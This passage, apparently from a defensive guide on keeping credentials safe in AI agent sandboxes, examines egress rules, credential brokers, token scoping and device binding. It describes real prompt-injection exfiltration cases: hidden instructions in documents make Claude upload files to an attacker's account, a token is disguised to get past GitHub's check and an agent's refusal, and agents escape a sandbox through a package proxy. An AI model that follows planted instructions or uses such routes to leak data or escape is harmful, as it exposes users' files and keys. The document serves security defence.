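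A proxy that inspects requests can be more selective. It decrypts each request, checks it and encrypts it again before passing it on. To do this, the proxy stands in for the real site, using a certificate of the kind that proves a website's identity. The sandbox must trust the certificate authority that issues it. Cloudflare (2026) creates a separate authority for each sandbox and keeps that authority's private key outside the sandbox. Vercel's firewall can distinguish requests by path, method and other details, so a developer could permit one function of a service and reject the others.

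Such rules are easy to get wrong. In Vercel's system, a rule applies only to the requests it matches, and all others go through unless the developer adds a final rule that rejects them. Some programs also need extra settings before they trust the proxy's certificates. Passwords and session cookies pass through the proxy, so it needs protection too.

Inspecting outgoing requests probably works better for an agent that calls documented APIs than for one that clicks through websites, because an API's documentation lists its functions. Web pages make many requests in the background, and a site's owner can change these without notice. A strict rule might then block legitimate use of a site, such as an accounting service.

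### Every function at an approved address

After the Cowork leak, Anthropic's engineers began to think of an allowlist as a "capability grant", which gives code in the sandbox every function available at each approved address. They had previously thought of it as a filter on destinations.

The wholesale firm would approve its webmail site so that the agent can read invoices, but attacker code could use the same site to email the SSH key to the attacker. The firm would also approve its cloud storage provider so that the agent can save backups, but if all the provider's customers share one address, the approval also covers uploads to an attacker's storage.

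An approved server may also have network access that the sandbox lacks. GitLab (2026) draws this lesson from the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Their sandbox couldn't reach the internet directly, but it could reach a package proxy, a server with internet access that fetches software on request. The agents found two previously unknown flaws in the proxy and used it to get out. GitLab therefore recommends checking what each approved server can connect to, as well as what data could leave through it, because an agent that takes over the server also gains its connections.

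That took considerable skill. The leaks from Cowork and NemoClaw needed no flaw in the approved service at all.

### Files uploaded from Claude Cowork

Cowork's virtual machine blocks connections to almost all addresses, but it has to allow Anthropic's API address because the product can't function without it. That address also accepts file uploads, and an uploaded file goes to the account whose API key is sent with the request.

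Rehberger had found this route before Cowork existed. In October 2025, Claude's chat service could run code with network access, and its default setting, "Package managers only", allowed connections to a short list of addresses, starting with Anthropic's API. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes an attack in which Rehberger planted instructions in a document that a user then asked Claude to summarize. Claude saved the user's latest conversation to a file and uploaded it to Rehberger's account with an API key he had supplied. The attack worked on the first try. Claude then refused it repeatedly, apparently because the API key was in plain view, until Rehberger found a version that worked.

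Rehberger reported the problem on October 25. The report was closed within an hour as out of scope, on the grounds that this was a model safety issue. Five days later, Anthropic confirmed that such leaks were in scope and blamed the closure on an error in its process. Rehberger had suggested fixing the problem by letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork, the security firm PromptArmor showed that the same route worked there. In the scenario in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents and adds a Word file like those people share online. The file looks like a guide to analyzing such documents but contains text too small and pale to see. Claude follows the hidden instructions and uploads the largest file available, a loan estimate with financial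 figures and partial Social Security numbers, to the attacker's account. Cowork does not ask for human approval at any point in the attack.

PromptArmor demonstrated this on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and then got Opus 4.5 to upload customer records in a different scenario. It published no success rates, but the network rule failed regardless of the model. The rule let the request through because the destination was an approved address, and it would have done the same for an attacker's program.

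Anthropic's fix resembles Rehberger's suggestion. Cowork gives each virtual machine its own token for the session, and a proxy now rejects any request to Anthropic's API that carries a different credential. The proxy also removes a way to make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because a request's origin can be identified only there. Once a request from Cowork reaches Anthropic's servers, it looks like any other customer's.

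With that placement, attacker code that gained administrator rights in the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy. The fix also covers only one address, and Rehberger thought it quite possible that other addresses on the chat service's default list allowed similar attacks.

The attackers in these demonstrations took documents and a conversation. In a sandbox like the invoice agent's, they could have used the same upload to take the SSH key.

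### Keys sent out of NVIDIA's NemoClaw

*Thinking Outside The Box* (Pearl, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Lasso got keys out of a sandbox run by NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for sandboxing OpenClaw agents. NemoClaw's network rules are stricter than a plain list of approved addresses, because they open each address only to particular programs. By default, two GitHub tools could contact GitHub.

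In Pearl's scenario, a user asks the agent to build a cryptocurrency price tracker from a malicious GitHub project. The project's instructions include installing a package, and a script in the package runs automatically during installation. The script uses the approved tools to open a pull request (a proposed change to a project) in the attacker's repository. The request contains OpenClaw's configuration file, with its API keys in plain text.

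The script had to log in to GitHub to open a pull request. Pearl put a token for the attacker's account in the package so that the attack would work even if the user had not set up a GitHub login. At first, GitHub spotted the token and revoked it, and OpenClaw refused to run the script. Pearl then disguised the token, and the attack got past both checks. OpenClaw recognized the script as malicious only after the keys had left.

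A second package searched for a way out by trying different programs and addresses until it found a combination that the rules permitted. It then sent recent lines of the agent's command history to Pearl's server on the chat service Discord every few minutes. OpenClaw raised no alarm. Pearl notes that an attacker who loses one such route can switch to another.

NVIDIA told Lasso that the attacks fell outside the scope of its vulnerability program and that NemoClaw uses its sandbox "to limit the impact of prompt injection scenarios". Pearl disputes that the sandbox limited the impact here. NVIDIA has a point, because the sandbox enforced its rules exactly as written and there was no ordinary bug to fix, but users could still lose their API keys.

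Pearl tested an early alpha version and had to change four settings first. One change let the program used in the second attack reach Discord. Another installed a GitHub tool that the default rules permitted but the sandbox lacked. These exact attacks would therefore not have worked on an unmodified copy, although a developer who wanted to use GitHub or Discord might well have made the same changes. By the time of publication, NVIDIA had dealt with three of the four gaps.

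Pearl concludes that a fixed list is "fundamentally insufficient" and that defense requires understanding what the agent is trying to do. The experiment doesn't establish this conclusion, which also suits Lasso's business of selling protection for AI systems. NemoClaw's rules checked the address and the program, but not whose account the data went to. A proxy could check that without inferring the agent's intentions.

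### An approved service and the attacker's account

In both Cowork and NemoClaw, the attacker used their own account on a service that the sandbox already trusted. Anyone can open an account with Anthropic, GitHub or Discord. The sandbox checked that the address was approved and the service checked that the login was valid, but neither checked that the account belonged to the user. An attacker could use any shared service that accepts uploads in the same way, including most cloud storage.

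Accepting only the user's own account works well for a service like Anthropic's file storage, because an outsider can't normally open files in that account. It works less well for services built for sharing. Attacker code using the user's own GitHub login could still open a pull request in a stranger's public project, where the stranger could read it. Email is worse, because the firm's own account can be used to email anyone. The firm would also have to restrict what the agent does at these services, for example by blocking it from sending webmail.

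### The certificate flaw in Vercel Sandbox

In October 2026, the security startup AIR reported a leak from Vercel Sandbox. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes a flaw involving how digital certificates are checked. AIR's researchers designed a certificate that code in the sandbox could send to an approved server. The certificate caused the approved server to contact the attacker's server and pass the information to it, so the sandbox itself never contacted the attacker's server.

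Anthropic now checks the account, but that might not stop this, because the approved server delivers the data itself. Two months earlier, Tuttle had warned in an article for Vercel that an attacker might turn a trusted service into a relay.

Niv Hoffman, AIR's chief technology officer, called the leak very hard to patch, which may be partly because the approved servers belong to other companies. According to Hoffman, Vercel said it needed time because it did not yet know how to fix the flaw. Vercel does not appear to have announced a fix since. AIR found no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack, but could not rule it out.

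A shorter list should reduce the risk, since it leaves fewer servers for an attacker to try, but some risk remains as long as the list includes a server the attacker can use.

### Why the logs look normal

A firewall that reads only site names can record when the sandbox connected to GitHub and perhaps how much data it sent. That record would look much the same whether the agent saved the firm's work or leaked its keys. Anthropic's engineers say that after a successful injection "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call", with no later sign that anything went wrong. In AIR's attack, the sandbox's log would not contain the address of the attacker's server.

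A secret can also leak without the logs showing it. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports on a flaw, now fixed, in which Docker could send a developer's key to an attacker without its logs showing that the request included the key.

An inspecting proxy can also record which account each request used. With that record, an unfamiliar account would have stood out in the Cowork case and in Pearl's GitHub attack. The log should be stored where the agent can't read it. Pearl found that code inside NemoClaw could read the sandbox's network log and use it to work out which routes were open.

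A clean log is therefore weak evidence that the secrets stayed in the sandbox. If the firm learns that its agent ran an attacker's program, it should revoke every secret the program could read, whatever the log contains.

### What egress control does for each secret

An attacker can steal every secret in the sandbox through a single open route. If the invoice agent can send email, the attacker's code can email out the SSH key and the cloud token along with the mailbox password, even if the rules for the accounting service are strict.

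The firm gains most by preventing the model API key and the cloud token from leaving the sandbox, if both work from any machine. If the firm moves the agent loop and its key out of the virtual machine, it can also take the model provider off the approved list. For the backups, the firm could approve only its own storage address, if the storage provider offers one, or have a proxy reject other customers' credentials.

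It is also worth preventing the mailbox password from leaving the sandbox, especially if login doesn't require a second factor. If the agent never needs to reply to suppliers, a proxy could block the webmail site's sending function, which is the most obvious way for a secret to get out. The firm would have to test that rule whenever the site changed.

The SSH key needs less protection from network restrictions if the archive server accepts logins only from the firm's own machines. The firm would still have to allow the connection by IP address, since Vercel's filter, for example, can't identify SSH traffic by domain name.

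Egress control protects the accounting session least, because attacker code can use the logged-in browser even if a rule stops the cookie from leaving the sandbox.

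## Keeping the secret outside the sandbox

Attacker code can't read or send out a secret that isn't in the sandbox. A developer can use a secret before the agent starts and then remove it, or keep it outside the sandbox in a program that adds it to the agent's requests.

### Removing secrets before the agent starts

Codex cloud, the version of OpenAI's coding agent that runs on OpenAI's servers, removes the user's secrets before the agent takes over. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, each task starts in a container with the user's code. Setup scripts install what the project needs, using the internet and any secrets the user has supplied. OpenAI then removes the secrets and, by default, cuts off the internet. Ordinary environment variables stay for the whole task, so a password entered as a variable instead of a secret isn't removed.

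This suits coding tasks that need a login only at the start, for example to download test data or a company's private packages. The agent can then write code and run tests without logging in. It doesn't need a login to put the result on GitHub either, because the user can open a pull request after the agent has finished.

However, OpenAI can't undo everything a setup script does with a secret. The scripts run in a separate command-line session, so the variables they set normally disappear, but a script can keep one by writing it to a file that later sessions, including the agent's, will read. OpenAI also keeps a copy of the prepared container for up to 12 hours to speed up later tasks. In business accounts, everyone with access to the environment shares that copy, so a script that saves a token to a file could expose it to several colleagues' agents.

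Secrets are also at risk during setup, because the scripts download and run other people's code with internet access. A malicious package, like the malicious versions of Nx, could read the setup secrets before OpenAI removes them. A careful developer would give each secret only to the command that needs it.

Removing secrets after setup doesn't work for any task in which the agent has to log in partway through. The invoice agent uses the accounting service for most of its job, so it couldn't work this way, but the firm could split the job. A small program on the host could download new invoices from the mailbox before the agent starts, then copy them to the archive server and the cloud after the agent finishes. The sandbox would no longer need the mailbox password, the SSH key or the cloud token. The agent would still need the accounting session, and it couldn't search the mailbox when an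 invoice referred to an earlier message.

### One request through a credential broker

A credential broker is for secrets that the agent needs throughout its work. In Docker Sandboxes, the broker is a proxy on the host. Suppose the wholesale firm runs its agent, including the agent loop, inside a Docker sandbox. An employee first stores the model API key in the host's password store. Docker can instead fetch the key from 1Password or Amazon's secrets manager when the proxy needs it, and by default keeps a copy on the host for 55 minutes.

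Inside the sandbox, the environment variable for the key contains a placeholder, such as "proxy-managed". When the loop calls the model, it puts the placeholder where the key would normally go, in a header (a labeled line at the top of a web request). According to Docker's *Architecture*, the request then leaves the virtual machine and reaches the proxy, which checks whether the network rules permit the destination. If they do, the proxy looks up the secret for that destination, replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request. The reply returns through the proxy to the loop.

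The placeholder is useless to a thief, but it doesn't restrict who can use the key from inside the sandbox. The proxy inserts the key whatever the variable contains, so any program in the sandbox can send a suitable request to the right address and have the proxy authenticate it. The variable exists mainly because some agents won't start without one.

Other agents check that the key has the expected format, and some services require it in the request body instead of a header. For these cases, Docker has an experimental feature called custom secrets, which creates a distinctive placeholder and replaces it with the real key wherever it appears in a request to the chosen addresses.

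Docker gives the agent administrator rights inside the virtual machine, but attacker code with those rights still can't read a key that the proxy manages.

### Why the proxy decrypts traffic

Most web services use HTTPS, which encrypts the whole request, including the headers. A proxy that only passes encrypted data along can't find or replace the placeholder. Like the inspecting proxies used for egress control, Docker's proxy therefore decrypts each request. It then inserts the key and encrypts the request again. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) describes this as "Man-in-the-middle by design", a reference to the attack in which someone secretly intercepts a connection.

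The proxy can therefore read everything the agent exchanges with the model provider, including the text of the firm's invoices. A developer can sometimes avoid interception by changing the service address in a program so that it sends requests straight to the broker, which adds the key and forwards them. This works only if the program allows a different address.

Claude Code on the web, Anthropic's hosted coding agent, connects to GitHub through a proxy that also checks what the agent is doing. According to Anthropic's October 2025 launch description, Git in the sandbox logs in to the proxy with a separate, limited credential. The proxy checks the credential and the operation, for example whether the agent is pushing to the branch set for the task, and then attaches the user's real GitHub token. Docker's proxy matches a secret mainly to a destination, so it can authenticate a request that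 has nothing to do with the task.

### The Corvic experiment

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether code in a sandbox could find a secret held by a broker. The researchers work for Corvic AI and tested the company's own product, Corvic Security Vault, on September 27, 2026. The agent's code can use a connector, a stored record that pairs a service's address with a secret. The vault adds the secret to requests for that address.

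The researchers ran two experiments, one with a connector for GitHub and the other with a connector for FRED, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They evaluated 16 probes, and each produced the expected security outcome they had set for it in advance.

In the GitHub experiment, the code requested the logged-in user's details without supplying a credential, and GitHub returned them, so the vault must have added one. The researchers also sent requests to echo services, which return whatever they receive, and found no login header in the replies. OpenAI's API rejected requests for lack of a login, so the vault had not sent the GitHub token there either. These results are more convincing than a search that finds nothing, because they show that the token was in use but was not sent to the other services tested.

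The researchers also looked for secrets inside the sandbox. They found 20 environment variables, none of which had a suspicious name or contained a recognizable token. They checked for 12 common credential files and found none. Requests to two cloud metadata services, which can give programs temporary credentials, timed out.

The FRED connector failed because it was set up to send the key in a header, while FRED requires it in the web address. FRED returned an error saying the key was missing. No secret leaked, and the researchers counted this as a functional failure, separate from the 16 security results. It shows a practical weakness of brokers, which must be set up to send each secret in the way the service requires. A user who can't get a connector to work may be tempted to put the key back in the sandbox.

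The failure also makes some of the security results less informative. The researchers searched for files and tried the metadata services only in the FRED experiment, where no successful request confirmed that the connector held a valid key. They looked for tokens partly by their usual opening characters, but a FRED key is just 32 letters and digits, so the search might have missed one in a variable with an ordinary name.

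Kenney and colleagues are open about what else they left out. They did not test:

- redirects, in which a service tells a program to send its request elsewhere;
- DNS rebinding, in which an attacker makes a name point to a different machine;
- theft of tokens when OAuth, a common system for granting access without sharing a password, renews them;
- the state that MCP connections keep between requests;
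- browser tools;
- an attacker who controls a connector's approved destination.

They also did not test many requests at once or check how the vault encrypts its secrets, separates customers or keeps its audit logs. Browser tools are the most important omission for a computer-use agent. The experiment shows the basic design worked in one product on one day, but 16 probes chosen by the product's makers can't show how well it would withstand a determined attacker.

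### Approved destinations that Docker did not enforce

On November 30, 2026, Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs disclosed a flaw in how Docker Sandboxes controlled where a secret could go. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* is named after the flaw's number in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities.

The flaw concerned third-party kits, which are packaged agent configurations that developers can download. A kit lists the services its agent uses and the addresses where the proxy should send each service's secret. When a developer first ran a kit, Docker asked for approval and recorded both the service and the addresses. But the proxy never checked the recorded addresses, according to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026). It checked only that the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic, then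 sent the real key to whatever addresses the current version of the kit listed.

An attacker could therefore publish an honest kit, wait for developers to approve it and then release an update that sent their keys elsewhere. Kennedy tested this with a dummy key and a local server. The first version of the kit named only Anthropic's API address. After replacing it with a version that named the test server, Kennedy created a new sandbox. Docker showed no new approval prompt, and the proxy delivered the dummy key to the server in readable form. Deleting the old sandbox did not cancel the approval.

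A malicious update could also add the attacker's server to the sandbox's list of permitted destinations without asking, so egress control would not have stopped the attack. The attacker could get the developer's key without tricking the model or escaping the virtual machine, even though the key, as Docker had promised, never entered the sandbox.

The flaw affected every version from 0.43.0 (released on September 15) up to but not including 0.55.0, on macOS, Windows and Linux. Thirteen built-in services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Google, shared the faulty code, though Kennedy tested only Anthropic. The research covered sandboxes on a developer's own computer, and it is not known whether Docker's cloud sandboxes ever had the problem.

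Kennedy and Docker rated the flaw differently on CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10. Kennedy first gave it 9.3 (critical), then lowered the score to 8.2 (high) because the attack depends on a file that the developer fetches, not a service that the attacker reaches over the network. Under a newer version of the scale, Kennedy gave it 6.9 and Docker 5.6, both medium. They disagreed about whether to count harm to the account that a stolen key opens. That harm would be the wholesale firm's main concern, so 6.9 is probably the more useful score.

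The attack worked only if the developer had approved the service and then launched the modified kit, according to Docker's description, which Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026) reproduces. A kit could not impersonate a built-in agent, and the approval prompt denied access by default. Docker's *Security model* says the product accepts kits only from Docker Hub, the company's public library, unless the user permits other sources. That makes some attacks harder, but a developer might trust a kit more because it is on Docker Hub.

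Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0, released the day Kennedy disclosed it. The proxy now enforces the approved destinations, which Docker records separately for API keys and OAuth logins. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响OpenAI、GitHub等AI服务* (2026), the proxy ignores any approval that lists no destinations.

Nobody has reported an attack that used the flaw, but the key did not appear in Docker's logs, so a victim might not have noticed. SC Media advises users to upgrade, review the approvals they have given and replace their keys if they see anything suspicious. A developer who ran an unfamiliar third-party kit during those 11 weeks might reasonably replace their keys anyway.

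### Secrets that reach the sandbox another way

A broker protects only the copy of a secret that it manages, not copies that reach the sandbox another way. On July 24, 2026, Docker added SSH access to its sandboxes. These connections copied credentials, including API keys and GitHub tokens, from the developer's environment variables into the sandbox. According to Docker's release notes (2026), the company stopped this by default five days later. In August, it fixed a similar problem in which SSH connections from Claude's desktop app exposed login tokens.

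A user can also deliberately let a real secret into the sandbox. One Docker setting lets chosen variables pass through SSH again, and another, meant for kits, sends in real OAuth tokens. The user may not realize how much protection this removes. Logging in to a third-party agent inside the sandbox can have the same effect.

Secrets can also enter the sandbox through project files. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a mode in which the agent works on its own copy of a code repository and can't change the original. But the agent can still read the original, including settings files that Git ignores. A developer could store a database password properly on the host and still expose a second copy in one of those files.

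A service can also send a secret back in its reply. When an OAuth login finishes, the service returns an access token and often a refresh token, which the program can use to get new access tokens. For logins that Docker manages, the proxy replaces these tokens with placeholders before the reply reaches the sandbox. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists a flaw in this masking, published in October 2026. The masking treated two spellings of a server's name as different although the network treated them as the same, so attacker code could reach the real login server while avoiding the masking. If the user then completed the login, both tokens could enter the sandbox.

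Docker's custom secrets could create a similar problem, because the proxy replaces their placeholders anywhere in a request. Suppose the firm used one for its mailbox password, and the agent typed the placeholder into the login form. Attacker code might then email the same placeholder to the attacker. If the proxy replaced it there too, the mail service would receive the real password in the message and could deliver it. A safer broker would replace the placeholder only in the password field of the login request. Docker recommends its standard method, which puts the secret in a header, whenever a service supports that method.

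### Other protocols and browser sessions

Docker's proxy adds secrets only to web requests. It forwards other permitted connections, such as those to a database, unchanged, so a program that logs in to a database would normally need the real password in the sandbox. For SSH, agent forwarding lets the sandbox use a key that stays on the host.

The proxy doesn't add secrets to every web request either. Docker runs two kinds of proxy, one for programs that use the sandbox's proxy settings and one that catches traffic from programs that don't. Both apply the network rules, but only the first adds secrets. A tool that ignores the settings would send its placeholder to the service, which would reject it.

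Some web services never receive the secret. Amazon's cloud tools, for example, use a secret key to calculate a signature for each request and send the signature instead of the key. If the signature was made with a placeholder, a proxy can't correct it by replacing text and would have to sign the request with the real key. If the firm kept its backups at Amazon, it would need a broker that could do this, or a separate program on the host to upload the files.

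Browser sessions are harder to keep outside the sandbox than API keys. An API key exists before the agent starts and stays the same between requests, whereas a website issues a session cookie after login and can change it at any time. A broker could in theory keep the real cookie on the host and give the browser a placeholder. But it would have to recognize every value that works as a login, including tokens that scripts on the page read and send themselves, and a change to the site could break it.

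The developer could instead keep the whole browser outside the sandbox. According to release notes from Docker (2026), version 0.53.0 added a setting that lets Claude Code, running inside a sandbox, use the Claude in Chrome extension on the host. The cookies stay in the host's browser, where code in the sandbox can't read them directly. But the agent can then also use the user's other logged-in accounts, unless the developer sets up a dedicated Chrome profile with only the logins the task needs.

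This is a large gap for a computer-use agent. The wholesale firm could fairly easily use a broker for its model key, but the accounting session would still be in the browser. Many products that keep API keys out of the sandbox would therefore leave this agent's most useful login where attacker code can find it.

### Whether a broker removes the risk or moves it

Removing a secret after setup protects it for the rest of the task if no copy remains. A broker has to protect the secret on every request, and a mistake in the broker can undo that protection. In the approval flaw, Docker did not check a destination. In another flaw on stack.watch's list, published in October, the proxy could forward a credential supplied by code in the sandbox alongside the real one. A service might then accept the request under the attacker's account and expose any data in the request. In November, Docker also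 stopped its proxy from inserting custom secrets that had no destination listed.

A broker also makes the sandbox's isolation more important, because the secrets are now on the host. The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026) reports two flaws in this isolation, which Docker fixed in version 0.42.0. One, with a severity score of 9.4, let code in a sandbox read and change files on a Mac host. The other exposed sockets, which programs on the host use to communicate. There were no reports of attacks using either flaw, but an attacker who reached the host might have been able to bypass the proxy and take secrets from other programs.

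Keeping many secrets together also makes a successful attack more damaging. Docker makes stored service secrets available to every sandbox by default, so a single redirected key could be the one all of a developer's agents use. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face's June 2024 disclosure that it had found unauthorized access to secrets customers had stored for their hosted applications. Hugging Face told affected customers to replace their credentials, though the disclosure did not establish that the intruder had taken every secret.

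So a broker moves some of the risk, but it probably also reduces the total. Attacker code can read a key in an environment variable as soon as it runs, whereas exploiting the approval flaw required a developer to approve a kit and then launch a malicious update. Docker could also fix that flaw for all its users in one release, while someone has to find and remove keys scattered across sandboxes one by one. stack.watch lists 12 vulnerabilities in Docker Sandboxes from 2026 that preceded the approval flaw, with an average severity of 6.6. That is a reason to install updates promptly, but it doesn't show that Docker's broker is worse than products that have received less scrutiny.

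Kenney and colleagues call this kind of broker "necessary rather than sufficient". They rated eight threats before and after adding the vault, on a scale where 25 is the most serious. The rating for finding a secret inside the sandbox fell from 20 to 4, but that for a connector with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements. The smaller drop makes sense because attacker code can still send requests through a broker that works correctly.

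The firm can limit the damage from a future broker flaw by giving the invoice agent its own model key. Docker lets a user assign a secret to a single sandbox, so if that key leaked, the firm could revoke it without interrupting its other agents.

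## Limiting what a usable secret can do

A credential broker keeps the wholesale firm's model key out of the virtual machine, but attacker code there can still send requests through the broker. The firm therefore also has to limit what an attacker can do with a secret they can use but can't read.

### Using a secret without reading it

Attacker code in the invoice agent's virtual machine could use the accounting service through the logged-in browser without opening the cookie file. If the host forwards its ssh-agent, the code could log in to the archive server without the private key.

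The IETF, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, warns that ssh-agent may not stop an attacker from "stealing use of those keys". 1Password similarly warns that once a user approves a key for a session with agent forwarding, the approval covers any new connection that uses the same key from the remote machine. An employee who approves the invoice agent's morning copy to the archive could also be approving an attacker's login.

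A secret that an attacker can copy is usually more useful to them than one they can only use inside the sandbox, because they can use the copy from their own computer after the sandbox is gone. Using a secret inside the sandbox requires running code there, where the network rules still apply, though a few minutes may be enough to delete an archive.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, gave this problem its usual name. It tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

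Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in its own folder, so the operating system let it write there. The company's billing file was in the same folder. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

The compiler had its own permissions and the user's, but no way to specify which to use for a particular file. Tymshare added a way to choose between the two sets, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a resource and grant permission to use it. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler one for the output file, and no ordinary user would have had one for the billing file.

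When the invoice agent reads a stranger's invoice and acts on it with the firm's permissions, it is in the same position as the compiler. A broker is in that position too if it adds the firm's key to any suitable request, no matter which program sent it.

Capabilities would help less here than at Tymshare, because the compiler was a non-malicious program that used the wrong permission by mistake. Attacker code can deliberately use every capability the agent holds, so the agent would have to hold very few at a time. For example, a program on the host could let the agent enter one invoice from one supplier, instead of giving it a session for the whole accounting service.

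Kenney and colleagues, who tested Corvic's vault, also cite the confused deputy, and their risk ratings reflect it. Each rating is likelihood times impact, both scored from 1 to 5. With the vault in place, indirect prompt injection falls from 25 to 12, the second-highest rating after the over-privileged connector, which is still at 15. The vault doesn't limit what a service lets a token do, and an injection targets the agent's choice of action rather than the secret.

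Since the ratings are judgments, a fall from 25 to 12 doesn't mean the danger has halved. Kenney and colleagues suggest running an established prompt-injection benchmark against an agent that uses the vault, which would replace the judgment with a measurement.

### Scope

Ganesan lists a 2025 case in which a malicious bug report in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read a user's private repositories and publish their contents. The agent's one token covered every repository the user could reach. If it had covered only the public repository, the same injection could not have exposed the private ones.

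Narrowing a secret's scope limits what an attacker can do whether they copy the secret or use it in place, because the service enforces the scope on every request. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate logins for reading and writing, and tokens that belong to one user instead of a shared administrator. Anthropic says companies can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than an agent that can change live data.

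The wholesale firm could restrict the cloud token to adding backups and the archive login to adding files. The accounting session is harder to restrict, because a browser session normally has all the rights of the person who logged in. If the accounting service supports it, the firm could create a separate user for the agent, with a role that can enter bills but not pay them or change a supplier's bank details.

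Limiting a secret's scope can't stop an attacker from misusing an action the agent needs. If the agent may enter bills, attacker code can enter a false one, and the service can't tell the two apart.

### Lifetime and the exposure window

The exposure window of a copied secret is the time during which a thief can use it. Measured from the moment of the theft, it is:

exposure window = the shorter of (time to expiry) and (time to detection + time to revocation)

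Suppose an attacker copies a cloud key that never expires. If the firm notices after 72 hours and revokes the key an hour later, the attacker has had 73 hours to use it. A token that expires an hour after it is issued would have given the attacker at most one hour, even if the firm had never noticed the theft.

Shortening the time a stolen secret works limits some harms more than others. If a thief runs up charges of $40 an hour on a stolen model key, the firm loses $2,920 in 73 hours but only $40 in one. A one-hour limit might not protect backups, though, because a thief could download them all in the first ten minutes.

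The one-hour limit also works only if the thief can't get another token. An agent that runs for more than an hour needs a way to renew its token, and attacker code in the same sandbox may be able to use it too. If the sandbox holds a refresh token, the thief can copy it and use it to get new tokens until it expires.

Even if there is nothing to copy, attacker code can request new tokens for as long as it runs. If the firm shuts down the sandbox at hour 73, a token issued just before then could work for almost another hour. Unless the service lets the firm cancel issued tokens, the attacker's access could last almost 74 hours, slightly longer than with the permanent key. A short token lifetime mainly protects against a thief who has lost access to the sandbox.

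Claude Cowork gives its virtual machine a short-lived session token. According to Anthropic, this token has fewer permissions than the user's own login. The user, or whoever manages the product, can revoke the token without affecting that login. This makes it easier to act on suspicion alone, because a false alarm interrupts only one task.

Anthropic has not decided whether agents in general should have their own identities or inherit the user's permissions, and suspects the answer will be a mix of the two. A separate identity is better for limiting damage because the firm can restrict or cancel it without affecting an employee.

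### Proof of possession

A program that uses a bound secret must show that it also holds the key the secret depends on, which is called proof of possession. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out a standard way to do this for access tokens:

1. The program creates a private key and a matching public key. When it asks for a token, it attaches a proof signed with the private key.
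2. The login server issues a token that works only with that key pair.
3. For each later request, the program signs a new proof that covers the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The service checks the signature against the public key that belongs to the token, and refuses the request if they don't match.

A thief who copies only the token can't sign a proof. If the private key is in hardware that doesn't release it, the thief can't copy the key either.

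Someone who controls the program for a while can get around this by signing proofs with future dates and taking them away with the token. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a work computer and uses them later from another machine, outside the bank's audit controls. A server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the server chose.

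### Device-bound browser sessions

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) apply the same idea to session cookies. When a user logs in to a site that supports DBSC, Chrome creates a key pair for that session in the computer's security hardware. According to Ackerman and colleagues, the site then issues short-lived cookies, and Chrome has to prove that it holds the private key each time it needs a new one. A stolen cookie still works in another browser, but it soon expires and the thief can't renew it.

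Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced on May 28 that DBSC was generally available in Chrome on Windows. It is on by default for Google Workspace customers, who can't switch it off, and also covers personal Google accounts. Other websites have to add support themselves.

Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction in session theft" for protected sessions but give no figure. Account misuse may also fall less than cookie theft, because some attackers may act from the victim's computer instead.

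Few agent sandboxes probably benefit from DBSC yet. Anthropic's reference container, for example, runs Firefox on Linux. In April 2026, Google planned to extend DBSC to macOS and was only exploring keys for devices without security hardware. The firm's accounting service would also have to support DBSC.

A site can weaken the protection too. Google's developer guide *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* says that if Chrome can't renew the short-lived cookie, for instance because the security hardware is busy, it falls back on a long-lived cookie if the site has set one. A site that accepts the long-lived cookie alone would presumably also accept a thief's copy of it.

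### When attacker code stays on the device

Binding gives little protection while attacker code is still running on the same machine as the key. W3C's draft specification, *Device Bound Session Credentials*, lists this case among its non-goals. The private key should stay in the hardware, but any program running as the user can still use it to sign things.

The attacker may be able to work from outside the sandbox. Fett and colleagues explain that code with access to the signing key can produce new proofs while the victim's program is online, and an attacker can use them with the token from another machine. The service would then receive valid proofs from an unfamiliar address.

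According to the W3C, an attacker who has tampered with the browser when a session starts can bind that session to their own key. If the firm logs in again on a compromised machine, the attacker could then keep using the new session after the firm deletes the sandbox. If the firm suspects an attack, it should therefore replace the virtual machine before logging in to the accounting service again.

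Binding still shortens misuse after the sandbox is shut down. If the attacker never got hold of a login or a renewal, their copied cookie stops working soon after the shutdown, whereas an ordinary session cookie might work for weeks. In the example with detection after 72 hours, binding doesn't prevent 73 hours of misuse from inside the sandbox, but it stops a thief from continuing the misuse indefinitely if nobody ends the session.

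The W3C adds that malware forced to act on the victim's device is easier to detect. That argument is weaker for an agent's sandbox, because monitoring software often can't see inside it and automated clicks at odd hours are normal there.

### The Agent Authenticator proposal

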